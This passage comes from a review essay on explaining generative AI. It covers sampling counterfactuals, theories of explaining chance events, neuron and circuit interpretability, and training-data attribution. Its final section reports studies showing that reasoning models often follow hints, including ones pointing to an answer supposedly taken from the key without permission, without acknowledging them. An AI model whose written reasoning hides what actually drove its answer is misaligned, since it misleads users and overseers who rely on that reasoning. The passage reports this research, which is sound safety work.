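n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385.

A drop from 0.8 to 0.3 takes only about a dozen runs to detect, so the study's usual ten is reasonable for large effects.

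Near the threshold, small batches can also produce false explanations. Suppose a ten-word headline leads to right-leaning stories 60% of the time, and masking any one word doesn't change that rate. By chance, a batch of ten stories will contain fewer than five right-leaning ones about 17% of the time. If the algorithm tests all ten words, there is about an 84% chance that at least one will look like an explanation. Goethals and colleagues write that their explanations "are correct", but ten runs are too few to support that for every word on the list. Running the headline and each of its ten masked versions 385 times would require 4,235 stories instead of 110.

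These are familiar estimation problems that more computation can solve. A correct explanation is still one that accurately describes how the prompt affects the model's behaviour. The extension view therefore handles this kind of question well, although answering it takes much more computation than it would for a classifier that needs only one run per input.

### Why this particular output appeared

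Even an unlimited number of runs would not show what one existing letter would have looked like with a different prompt. Finding that out requires separating the model's probabilities from the random numbers the sampler used. Ravfogel and colleagues do this with the Gumbel-max trick. The sampler takes the logarithm of each token's probability, adds a random number drawn from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, and picks the token with the highest total. This picks each token with exactly the probability the model gave it.

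Take the earlier sentence "The weather today is". Suppose the random numbers for "sunny", "cold" and "strange" are 0.2, 1.5 and 0.4, and that mentioning July in the prompt would change the probabilities to 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05:

| | "sunny" | "cold" | "strange" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Logarithm plus random number | −0.31 | 0.30 | −1.90 |
| Probability with July | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
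| Logarithm plus the same random number | −0.02 | −0.40 | −2.60 |

The model originally wrote "cold" because that token had the highest total. With the same random numbers and the new prompt, it would have written "sunny". This explains one particular output, whereas the probabilities alone show only that "cold" would have become less likely.

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to changes in the text. In one example, a model generates the answer that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. If the user changes "blue" to "purple" and the model continues with new random numbers, the next sentence thanks the user for asking. With the original random numbers, the next sentence describes purple as the colour of lavender, which preserves the structure of the first answer. Chatzi and colleagues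 record the random number generator's state at every step, because restarting it from the same seed may put the random numbers in the wrong positions when the altered text has a different length.

Usually nobody has recorded the random numbers used to generate a text. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore use hindsight sampling, which draws from the sets of random numbers that would have made the model write the observed text. For each position, the algorithm draws a total for the token that appeared, then lower totals for all the others. Many sets of random numbers fit the same text, so repeating the procedure can give several possible counterfactuals.

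They used this method to check whether changes to a model had side effects. One technique edited GPT-2 XL so that it would place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. When the model continued the openings of 500 unrelated Wikipedia sentences, the original and counterfactual texts differed by a normalised edit distance of 10–15%, whereas an ideal edit would have left them identical. This was the most precise technique they tested. Sentences about the museum itself also changed. In one original sentence, a Bernard le Gendre established the Louvre in Paris in 1308, and in its counterfactual, Pope Hadrian established it in Rome in 1108. Across 75 such sentences, 54.6% of the counterfactuals put the Louvre in Rome and the rest still put it in Paris.

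The random numbers can have practical uses beyond explanation. *Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) uses hindsight sampling to write improved versions of students' work that stay close to the originals. A setting controls how strongly the recovered random numbers influence the new text. The method's success shows that these numbers help keep the new text similar to the original, but they do not explain how the original was written, because it came from a student rather than a language model.

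By the method test, holding the random numbers fixed is a small step from existing XAI. If the random numbers count as part of the input, the system becomes deterministic, and a researcher can change the prompt and keep everything else the same, as with a classifier. Chatzi and colleagues also cite work that applied the technique before it was used on language models, to sequences of decisions, the timing of events and the predictions of experts.

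However, keeping each token's random number the same does not always preserve what matters about an output. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a game in which a model meets a bear and chooses option 2, to hide. If the model had met a lion instead, option 2 would have been to face the animal. The token-level method favours "2" again because the model chose it before, even though the choice now means the opposite. Pona and colleagues instead carry over a property of the action, such as caution, and find the options in the new scene that fit it. This gives more sensible counterfactuals, but someone has to choose the property, as with a scalarizer.

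### Two samplers with the same probabilities

A deeper difficulty with explaining a particular output is that the model's probabilities do not determine how the sampler turns random numbers into text, and different samplers can give different counterfactuals. Suppose a letter has a 0.6 probability of containing an apology, and an edit to the prompt would lower this to 0.4. Let u be a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1.

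Sampler A produces an apology whenever u is at most p, where p is the current probability of an apology. Sampler B does the same if p is at least 0.5. If p is lower, it produces an apology when u is greater than 1 − p. Both produce apologies in 60% of letters before the edit and 40% afterwards:

| | Sampler A | Sampler B |
|---|---|---|
| Apology before the edit | u ≤ 0.6 | u ≤ 0.6 |
| Apology after the edit | u ≤ 0.4 | u > 0.6 |
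| Apology in both cases | 40% of values of u | Never |
| Chance that an existing apology survives | 0.4/0.6 ≈ 67% | 0% |

A customer who received an apology might ask whether the edited prompt would have produced one too. It probably would have with sampler A, and certainly would not have with sampler B. Rerunning the two prompts with new random numbers cannot show which answer is right, however many times it is done, because the samplers produce apologies equally often. As Ravfogel and colleagues explain, counterfactuals require an assumption about the sampling mechanism that cannot be derived from the probabilities alone.

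This example also appears to contradict a remark by Franceschi and colleagues that distributional values do not depend on how one represents the random draw, provided that the representation gives the right probabilities. Suppose the edit removes one sentence from the prompt, and that including this sentence raises the probability of an apology from 0.4 to 0.6. Under sampler A, adding the sentence creates an apology for 20% of the values of u and never removes one. Under sampler B, it creates an apology for 60% of the values and removes one for the other 40%. The probability that the sentence changes the result is therefore 0.2 under sampler A and 1 under sampler B.

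Their proof assumes that the difference between the outputs with and without the sentence has a fixed distribution. But a model that supplies only probabilities fixes the distribution of each output without fixing their joint distribution. The remark holds only if the joint distribution is fixed in advance. Sharing the random number is not enough to fix it, since both samplers do that. The ordinary Shapley value is unaffected, because the average change is 0.2 under both samplers. Their formulas for yes-or-no outputs are also correct for sampler A, which is the one they use.

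Sampler B is designed to behave oddly. If a letter has no apology before the edit, sampler B adds one afterwards, even though the edit makes apologies less likely. A condition called counterfactual stability rules this out. In an example from Chatzi and colleagues, a model chooses token A, which has a probability of 0.6, over token B, which has a probability of 0.4. If a change raises A to 0.7 and lowers B to 0.3, the condition requires the model to still choose A. When there are only two possible results, this condition leads to sampler A's answer of 67%.

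With more than two options, several samplers can satisfy the condition and still disagree. To single out the Gumbel-max trick, Ravfogel and colleagues add an assumption from a 1927 theory of human choice by the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Each option gets a fixed score plus its own independent random number from a common distribution, and the option with the highest total is chosen. Under that assumption, the random numbers must come from the Gumbel distribution to match a language model's probabilities. They defend the assumption on grounds of precedent and simplicity, and acknowledge that other choices are possible.

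A common way of sampling shows why this matters. It lays the tokens along a line from 0 to 1, gives each a length equal to its probability, and chooses the token on which u lands. In the weather example, "cold" fell from 0.3 to 0.15 when the prompt mentioned July. If the order on the line is "sunny", "cold", "strange", an output that was originally "cold" stays "cold" after the change 33% of the time. If "cold" comes first and "sunny" second, it stays "cold" 50% of the time. The order is arbitrary and unrelated to the weather or to what the model learned.

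A company that records its sampler's code and random numbers could therefore give a true answer about a particular output, but part of that answer might be about the order of a list. Without those records, a counterfactual about one output is true only relative to an assumed sampler. Researchers should state that assumption or use a result that does not depend on it, such as the change in probability. The same problem would affect a classifier that drew its labels at random. It depends on whether a system samples its outputs, and some generative models can work without sampling.

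### What counts as explaining a chance event?

*Explainable Generative AI*, the review from Jyväskylä, takes the more radical position that explanations of generative systems should describe the mechanisms that shape a range of possible outputs, rather than the causes of a single one. It links this position to theories of scientific explanation that emphasise mechanisms and probabilities. Philosophers have discussed for decades whether an individual chance event can be explained, and most of the best-known theories allow it.

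Carl Hempel's account from the 1960s is the most restrictive. In his view, a statistical explanation shows that an event was to be expected, so it has to give the event a high probability. If penicillin cures nearly all infections of a certain kind, then giving a patient penicillin can explain the patient's recovery. On this account, one could explain why a model wrote "sunny" if that word had a probability of 0.95, but not why it wrote "cold" if that word had a probability of 0.3.

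Richard Jeffrey objected in 1969 that this treats likely and unlikely results of the same process differently for no good reason. If a biased coin usually lands heads, we understand an occasional tails as well as we understand heads, because the same process and probabilities account for both. Jeffrey thought that describing that process is generally all the explanation there is. His view is the closest to the Jyväskylä reviewers', but he still treats individual results as something to understand and explain.

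Wesley Salmon focused on whether a factor changes an event's probability, rather than on whether the event was highly probable. Someone who takes vitamin C for a cold will very probably recover within a couple of weeks, but the vitamin does not explain the recovery if the person would have been just as likely to recover without it. A factor can also help explain an unlikely event by making it less unlikely. Feature attribution for generated text follows much the same principle. A remark about a six-week wait helps explain an apology if it makes one more likely, whether or not an apology was likely overall.

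Peter Railton's 1978 theory is the most direct challenge to the review, because it uses a mechanism to explain a single event. His example is the radioactive decay of one uranium nucleus, which is extremely improbable in any short period. Railton explains the decay by deriving its probability in that period from the physical mechanism, then adding that the nucleus did decay. An equivalent explanation for a language model would show how the prompt and the model's computations gave "cold" a probability of 0.3, then add that the sampler drew it. Understanding the mechanism is part of explaining the single output, so researchers do not have to choose between the two.

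David Lewis argued in 1986 that explaining an event means giving information about its causes, and that chance events have causes too. But he also argued that if a chance process could have led to either of two results from the same starting point, we can explain the result that occurred but not why it occurred rather than the other. The prompt and the model's training help cause the word "cold", but they would have been the same if the sampler had drawn "sunny".

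This supports a narrower claim than the review's. When two runs share the same prompt, model and earlier text, these cannot explain why the runs gave different answers. This limit holds only if the explanation leaves out the random numbers used in sampling. Software usually generates these with a deterministic algorithm that starts from a seed, so the two runs did not have identical causes. In the weather example, "cold" was chosen over "sunny" because "cold" received a random number of 1.5 and "sunny" received 0.2. This is a correct causal explanation of a single output, though it would rarely help a user.

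There are also practical reasons to explain single outputs. Goethals and colleagues point to Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them and rely on a high-risk AI system. A person affected by such a decision needs to know about their own case. A description of all the letters the system might have written could be part of the answer, but they would also need an explanation of how the actual letter came about.

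Much of that letter can still be explained, because chance does not affect every word equally. In the earlier two-token model, the first token was "Bad" with a probability of 0.4, and "news" then followed with a probability of 0.9. If the output was "Bad news", the first token could easily have been different, but the second was very likely given the first. A causal account of this output can identify the word where chance made the most difference and explain how the rest followed from it.

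## Looking inside the model and back to its training data

When a language model writes "cold" instead of "sunny", the sampler's random numbers can explain why that word was chosen, but not why "cold" had a probability of 0.3. That probability depends on the prompt and the model's parameters, and the parameters depend on the training data. Researchers can therefore look for an explanation in the network's internal computations or in its training examples.

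The Jyväskylä review, *Explainable Generative AI*, includes model internals and training data among its reasons for a separate theory. It argues that large models spread their latent representations over so many components that researchers struggle to find the ones responsible for a particular effect, and that reliance on huge datasets makes individual outputs harder to trace. It also argues that feature attribution has "clearer interpretive value" in discriminative models. This comparison is uneven because it sets the internals of generative models against the inputs of discriminative ones. Applying the same method to the internals of both is a fairer test.

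### Circuits in an image classifier

A neuron in a network multiplies the activity of each neuron in the previous layer by a learned weight, adds up the results, and typically passes the total on only if it is positive. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced these weights through InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They used "circuit" to mean a set of connected neurons and the weights between them. In one circuit, a neuron responds to cars by combining wheel detectors near the bottom of its field of view with window detectors near the top.

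Olah and colleagues used several methods to test their account of neurons that respond to curves. They looked at which photographs activated the neurons, showed them artificial curves at many angles, and checked which later neurons used their output. They also set the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, based only on their account of how the original worked, and it behaved much like the original.

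Other neurons were harder to interpret this way. One responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships. Olah and colleagues suggested that the cause was superposition, in which a network spreads a concept over many neurons so that it can represent more concepts than it has neurons. In their example, the car neuron's signal seemed to pass to neurons in the next layer that mainly responded to dogs.

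A small example shows how superposition could work. Two numbers can represent three concepts if each concept has its own direction: (1, 0) for dogs, (−0.5, 0.87) for cars and (−0.5, −0.87) for boats. A later neuron detects a concept by multiplying the concept's direction by the current pair entry by entry, adding the results and replacing a negative total with zero. A photograph of a dog gives (1, 0), which produces 1 for dogs and 0 for the others. A photograph of a dog and a car gives the sum of their directions, (0.5, 0.87), which produces only about 0.5 for each. The scheme works well if dogs and cars rarely appear together, but neither number in the pair corresponds to a single concept.

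Distributed representations were thus a recognised obstacle to explaining a classifier before circuit analysis reached today's language models.

### One method on a classifier and a generator

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) came closest to a direct comparison. It studied a classifier that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as "ski resort", and generators that create pictures of kitchens and churches. The generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are trained to produce pictures that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones.

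In both cases the team looked at units, which are learned filters that each produce a map of activity over the picture. They marked where a unit's activity was in its top 1% and compared those places with objects outlined by a separate segmentation network. The score is the area where the marked places and the object overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. If a unit is active over 100 pixels, trees cover 200 and the two share 60, the score is 60/240 = 0.25. The comparison used objects in the input photograph for the classifier and objects in the finished picture for the generator, because the generator's units are active before the picture exists and help to create it.

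Both networks had units that matched objects nobody had labelled in training. One unit in the classifier responded to airplanes, although the training labels named only scenes such as "airfield" and "hangar". Object units were most common in the last of the classifier's filter layers and in the middle of the generator. The matches were often loose, since the team counted any score of at least 0.04 and the airplane unit scored 0.09. Switching units off gives better evidence of what they do:

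| | Classifier | Generator |
|---|---|---|
| Units switched off | The 20 (of 512) that mattered most for "ski resort" | The 20 (of 512) that best matched trees |
| Main effect | Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 53.5%, where guessing gives 50% | The number of tree pixels fell by 53.3% |
| Effect on the rest | Accuracy over all scenes fell from 53.3% to 52.6% | Buildings stayed, and parts hidden behind trees appeared |

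The four most important units for ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four lowered accuracy to 64.0%, and keeping only the top 20 units left it at 77.7%.

The experiment shows that small groups of units have specific effects in both networks, but it cannot show which network spreads its concepts across more units. Removing 20 units nearly abolished the classifier's ability to recognise ski resorts, while removing the generator's tree units left almost half the tree pixels. But the team chose the classifier's units by the damage their removal caused and the generator's units by how well they matched trees. The two measures of damage also have different scales.

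Bau and colleagues turned on 20 "door" units in the generator at different places in church scenes. On a building, this often produced a door whose size and style suited the wall. On a tree or in the sky, it almost never produced one, so the network's later layers must take the surroundings into account. Turning on units in a classifier can change only the label, which would reveal much less about how objects relate to their surroundings. An earlier paper, *GAN Dissection* (2018), had also experimented on units to find and remove those that caused visible flaws in generated pictures.

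Generation therefore made the internals easier to study in this respect. The method needed only a small change, considering objects in the output instead of objects in the input.

### Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing

If single neurons mix several concepts, researchers can try to separate them with a sparse autoencoder, which turns a layer's activity a into a longer list of features f and then tries to reconstruct a from it:

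f = max(0, Wa + b), â = Vf + c.

Training chooses W, V, b and c to minimise

‖a − â‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ.

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction â. The second penalises feature activity, which keeps most features at zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. In the earlier example, a successful autoencoder would recover separate features for dogs, cars and boats from the two mixed numbers.

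These formulas do not depend on what the network produces. Researchers developed the method mostly for language models, but Liv Gorton applied it to InceptionV1 in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024). The method revealed curve detectors that were not visible in individual neurons and split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts. On any network, common summary scores can look good even when the parameters are random, so a good score does not prove that the features reflect something the network learned.

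Circuit tracing connects such features to explain one output. Language models alternate between attention, which moves information between tokens, and layers of neurons that process each token separately. A transcoder is a variant of the sparse autoencoder that learns to predict the output of one of these neuron layers from its input. After replacing the layers with transcoders, researchers can calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the score of the next token. They discard the weak connections, keep the rest as the circuit, and test it by changing features and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

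nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, describes an attempt to do this for all of GPT-2. Attention required transcoders of a different design because it mixes information from several tokens. That is an adaptation to the architecture, and a text classifier with attention would need it too. In the survey by Palikhe and colleagues, mechanistic interpretability appears only under decoder-only models, the type behind most chatbots, which might suggest that it belongs to generation. The history of circuits in InceptionV1 shows that this pattern reflects where researchers have lately applied the method.

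Circuit tracing also starts from a single number, such as the score of one next token. It can explain why a model wrote "Austin" after a question about a state capital in the same way it could explain a label. To explain a whole letter, researchers would need a circuit for each token or some way to combine the circuits, so the problem of many-part outputs arises here too.

The auxiliary networks may not be necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's own neurons are as sparse a set of features as a sparse autoencoder's, and used them to trace circuits directly. In one test of subject-verb agreement, a circuit of roughly a hundred neurons was enough to control the model's behavior.

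### Are neurons readable after all?

In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* withdrew the car example that had introduced superposition. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, had found that no later neuron recovers the car signal from the dog neurons, so the network was not storing it there. Cammarata attributes most of the apparent tangle to InceptionV1's design and to weak tools. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same training data and model size.

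The essay makes a similar argument about language models. In a preliminary audit of the model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated the positive and negative activity of each neuron separately. About 90% of these halves had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Many halves that look mixed seem to have started with one idea and expanded to related ones. One neuron first responded to "iy", then to "diy" and finally to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how strong an activation must be to count and on what counts as one job.

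According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron that activates for cats and cars is responding to a V shape they share. Olah and colleagues considered this kind of explanation in 2020 and rejected it because images designed to activate the neuron showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. With enough ingenuity, people can find something in common between almost any two things, so an interpretation needs to make predictions that could fail.

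*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested such predictions on a newer Qwen model. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron they studied, and a second model used the descriptions to judge whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The second model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, a fairly easy comparison. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues still found some neurons that were truly polysemantic.

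Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the output. One neuron in a Llama model helps produce the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so it does the same thing in two very different contexts. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

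They also found that facts are distributed, since making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. Those neurons, however, generally represented concepts related to the fact. The Jyväskylä review conflates being distributed with being uninterpretable, but a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be interpretable.

Critics doubt that readable neurons are enough to understand the model. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people currently understand less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in most of their model's neuron layers, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai,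 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the rise in error within the same limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

At that rate, a letter of 500 tokens would involve 143 million neuron activations. Explaining one property of the letter may take far fewer, as the circuit for verb agreement suggests, but nobody could read a complete account. This obstacle comes from the model's size and would remain if the largest Gemma model were used only as a yes-or-no spam filter. In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-standing focus on breaking models down completely into understandable parts, mainly to work on more immediate safety problems.

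The 2026 findings undermine the claim that distributed representations make generative models different in kind from other models. Both the classic evidence for tangled neurons and some of the best evidence against them came from classifiers. The findings do not show that language models are easy to understand, because they rest on preliminary audits and a small number of models.

The advantage that Bau and colleagues found in generators extends to text. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap changed a model's behaviour by adding the outputs of chosen neurons, which worked about as well as methods that require training. Someone who thinks a neuron makes a model more polite can increase that neuron's output and read the letter the model then writes.

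### Influence functions and TRAK

Training-data attribution asks a different question: which examples made the network the way it is? For a chosen output f, the effect of training example i is approximately

τᵢ = (θ − θ₋ᵢ) · ∇f(θ),

where θ stands for the model's parameters and θ₋ᵢ for the parameters it would have had without example i. The first factor is the change in the parameters. The second, the gradient, describes how f responds to a small change in each of them.

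A model might have one parameter, the average of the training numbers 2, 4, 6 and 12. The parameter is 6, and without the 12 it would be 4. If the output is the square of the parameter, its gradient at 6 is 12. Multiplying the change in the parameter by this gradient gives an estimated effect of 2 × 12 = 24 for the training number 12. The true effect is 36 − 16 = 20. The estimate is too large because the gradient is smaller at 4 than at 6.

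For a neural network, the gradient is easy to compute but θ₋ᵢ is not. Influence functions estimate it without retraining, but the estimate can be inaccurate for deep networks. TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023 to make attribution practical for large classifiers, replaces the network with an approximation that is linear in its parameters, which makes the effect of removing an example much easier to calculate. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023) explains that TRAK also averages its estimates over several trained copies of the network, because training involves chance.

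The usual way to check the scores is to retrain models on random subsets of the data. Suppose examples A, B and C have scores of 3, 1 and −2. Adding up the scores predicts 4 for a model trained on A and B, 1 for A and C, and −1 for B and C. If the three retrained models give outputs of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the predictions are in the right order. The linear datamodeling score measures this agreement in ranking over many random subsets.

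### Choosing what to trace in an image generator

Applying TRAK to a diffusion model requires decisions that aren't needed for a classifier, which outputs a label. Georgiev and colleagues point out that some training images may be responsible for a picture's background and others for the object in front. They also note that it is less obvious how to compare the original model with a retrained one, since each can produce many pictures.

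Their solution is to follow the picture as it emerges from the noise. From any step, the system can finish the same half-made picture several times with fresh noise. The results vary widely at early steps but are almost identical near the end. For one generated picture of a horse, the team used a classifier to measure how many of these versions showed a horse. The denoising steps count down to zero, and the share showing a horse rose sharply between steps 650 and 500. Those are therefore the steps to examine when looking for the training images responsible for the horse.

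At each step, the method attributes to the training data a number that describes the distribution of possible endings, such as an estimate of how likely the model is to produce them. This number is a scalarizer for one stage of the process, and choosing it allowed the team to apply TRAK. Working on one step at a time also made it feasible to compute the gradients.

Georgiev and colleagues found that the same training image could help produce a picture at early steps and work against it at later ones, so the choice of step can reverse the answer. According to *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models* (2024), the scores that Zheng and colleagues (2023) present in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* average over the steps. An image with an influence of 0.4 in the first half of the process and −0.4 in the second would score zero.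 Averaging suits someone who wants one score for the whole picture, but separate scores for each step are more useful for asking about one part of it, such as the horse.

Both teams checked their scores by retraining. Georgiev and colleagues removed the most influential training images, trained a new model and measured how the distribution of possible final images had changed. They also adapted the linear datamodeling score. The logic is the same as for a classifier, except that they compare two distributions of images.

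Zheng and colleagues altered TRAK in ways that its theory does not justify. For instance, they took gradients of the size of the network's output rather than of the error that training had minimised. Surprisingly, the altered version, D-TRAK, consistently outperformed the original in tests that involved retraining. The method and the test had carried over to diffusion models, but the theory did not predict which version would work best.

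Researchers can also attribute properties of a model's output as a whole to its training data. *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models* uses Shapley values to divide credit for properties such as overall image quality among the people or organisations that supplied the data. This partly fills the gap in explaining image generators that run without a prompt.

### Influence and matching text in language models

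For a language model, the natural quantity to attribute is the log-probability of an answer, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. A training document's influence on the answer is the sum of its influences on the tokens, because the formula for τᵢ multiplies by a gradient and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. If a document contributes 0.02, 0.30 and −0.05 to the three tokens of an answer, its total influence is 0.27. The answer is about 31% more probable than it would be without the document, because e^0.27 ≈ 1.31. Like ContextCite, this calculation holds the earlier tokens fixed, so it measures only direct influence.

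*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse et al., 2023) applied the older technique to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The most influential training passages often shared words with the output in smaller models, but in the largest they more often shared an idea, sometimes in another language. Retraining a model of this size to check each passage would take far too much computation, whether the model is a generator or a classifier, so the evidence for these influence scores is weaker than for Koh and Liang's digit classifier.

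Searching for matching text takes much less computation. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, works with the institute's OLMo language models, whose training data are public. It finds stretches of an answer that appear word for word in trillions of tokens of training text, prioritises long and unusual ones, and shows the documents that contain them, usually within seconds. A user can see, for example, that a suspicious date in an answer also appears on a particular web page.

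Such a match does not show that the page caused the answer. If the sentence appears in 1,000 documents, removing one of them would probably change almost nothing, even though it matches perfectly. A model can also produce a common phrase without having learned it from any document that contains the whole phrase. It may also have learned how to form such sentences from a document that shares no distinctive phrase with the answer.

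Chang and colleagues measured this difference in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), using a model with 8 billion parameters and more than 160 billion tokens of training text. A conventional text search was better at finding passages that stated a given fact, while their gradient-based method was better at finding passages that affected the model's prediction. Some of the passages that affected the prediction only reinforced general patterns, such as which names are common. The passages found in these two ways became more alike as models grew and trained on more text.

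Resemblance is just as unreliable a guide to which training images shaped a generated picture. In experiments by Georgiev and colleagues, the training images that pushed a picture away from its final form looked more and more like it as generation went on. Crediting the most similar images could therefore mean crediting ones that made the result less likely.

### What carried over, and what did not

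Under the method test, most of these techniques are adaptations of older ones. Researchers changed only which picture they compared with a unit's activity, or which number they traced to the data. They took sparse autoencoders in the opposite direction, from language models to a classifier. Generating output in several steps adds a choice that a one-step classifier does not require.

Most of the questions carried over too. "Which neurons produced this?" and "Which examples taught the model this?" make sense for both labels and letters. But whether a passage or picture is a copy, which matters to people with a legal interest in where it came from, is a question about open-ended outputs. Diffusion models sometimes reproduce training images, as Georgiev and colleagues mention. A classifier that answers "dog" has not copied anything, even though that label appears thousands of times in its training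 set. Establishing whether a passage was copied takes both kinds of evidence: a close match, and reason to believe that the model would not have produced the passage without having seen it.

The standard of correctness has changed least. An account of a circuit should predict what happens when someone alters the circuit, and an attribution to data should predict what happens when someone removes the data. With generators, the prediction often concerns a distribution of outputs. The same can be true of classifiers, because training is partly random and the same data can yield different models, so this does not by itself support the Jyväskylä reviewers' call for a new standard. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) that attribution should predict how the data affect the whole distribution of outputs over repeated training runs, and they show that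 influence functions already approximate this. Comparing those outputs is easy when they are probabilities of one label, but comparing generated letters again requires a scalarizer.

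## Explanations taken from a system's written reasoning and actions

Tracing circuits or training examples takes special tools and usually access to a model's parameters, but many language models also leave a record that anyone can read. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. An agent's log also includes the tools it called and what they returned. Together these form the system's trace. A typical credit classifier returns only a score, and XAI researchers have usually had to construct explanations from outside the system. If traces explain outputs, some generative systems produce their own explanations. This makes the trace the strongest candidate so far for something new in explaining generative AI.

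### Reasons before the answer and reasons after it

Reasoning that a language model writes before its answer can affect the answer, as any earlier output can, but a justification written afterwards cannot. Suppose a model multiplying 17 by 24 writes 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68 before answering 408. If someone changes the 68 to 78 and the model then answers 418, the answer depends on the written step. If the model still answers 408, it reached the result without relying on that step.

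*CASE* (2026) represents these possibilities with arrows between the instruction Z, the reasoning X and the answer Y. In the faithful chain, Z → X → Y, the instruction affects the answer only through the reasoning. A shortcut, Z → Y, bypasses the reasoning.

Written reasoning can also cause an answer without mentioning what shaped the reasoning. Suppose a prompt says that a professor favours option B, and this leads the model to write a chemistry argument for B. Changing the argument might change the answer, but someone reading it would not learn about the professor's influence. Researchers therefore use different tests for whether the reasoning causes the answer and whether it mentions what influenced the model.

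### Hints that go unmentioned

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known test of whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. Models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, so faithful reasoning should have mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) says that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, they still mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

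Young ran a similar test on 12 models with public parameters, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a hint in the prompt moved the model to the hinted answer. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the model's reasoning openly relied on the hint. It did in 69.7% of these cases, with rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size was almost unrelated to the rate.

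DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its score in the earlier study. Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment, and the model itself may have changed in the meantime. The choice of judge also matters a great deal. A second procedure searched the reasoning for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three language models:

| Hint | Claude's judgement | Phrase search and panel |
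|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The second procedure ranked Qwen3.5-27B first of the 12 models, at 98.9%, while Claude's judgements ranked it seventh, at 68.3%. One likely reason is that a model can mention the professor in its reasoning and then argue for the answer on other grounds. A phrase search counts that as an acknowledgment, but a judge looking for reliance on the hint may not. A figure such as 25% therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model.

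The results also depend on which text people read. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgment. The gap may instead arise because final answers are short and the prompt did not ask what influenced them. In either case, a user who reads only the final answer usually sees no mention of the hint.

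The trace is a new source of evidence, but an existing method for studying a model's internals can detect such influences at least as well. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes a study by Mirtaheri and Belkin that used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Probes applied before the model had written any reasoning predicted whether it would use a hint as well as a language model did after reading the whole trace. Probes applied after the reasoning did better than that language model.

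### Changing a written step

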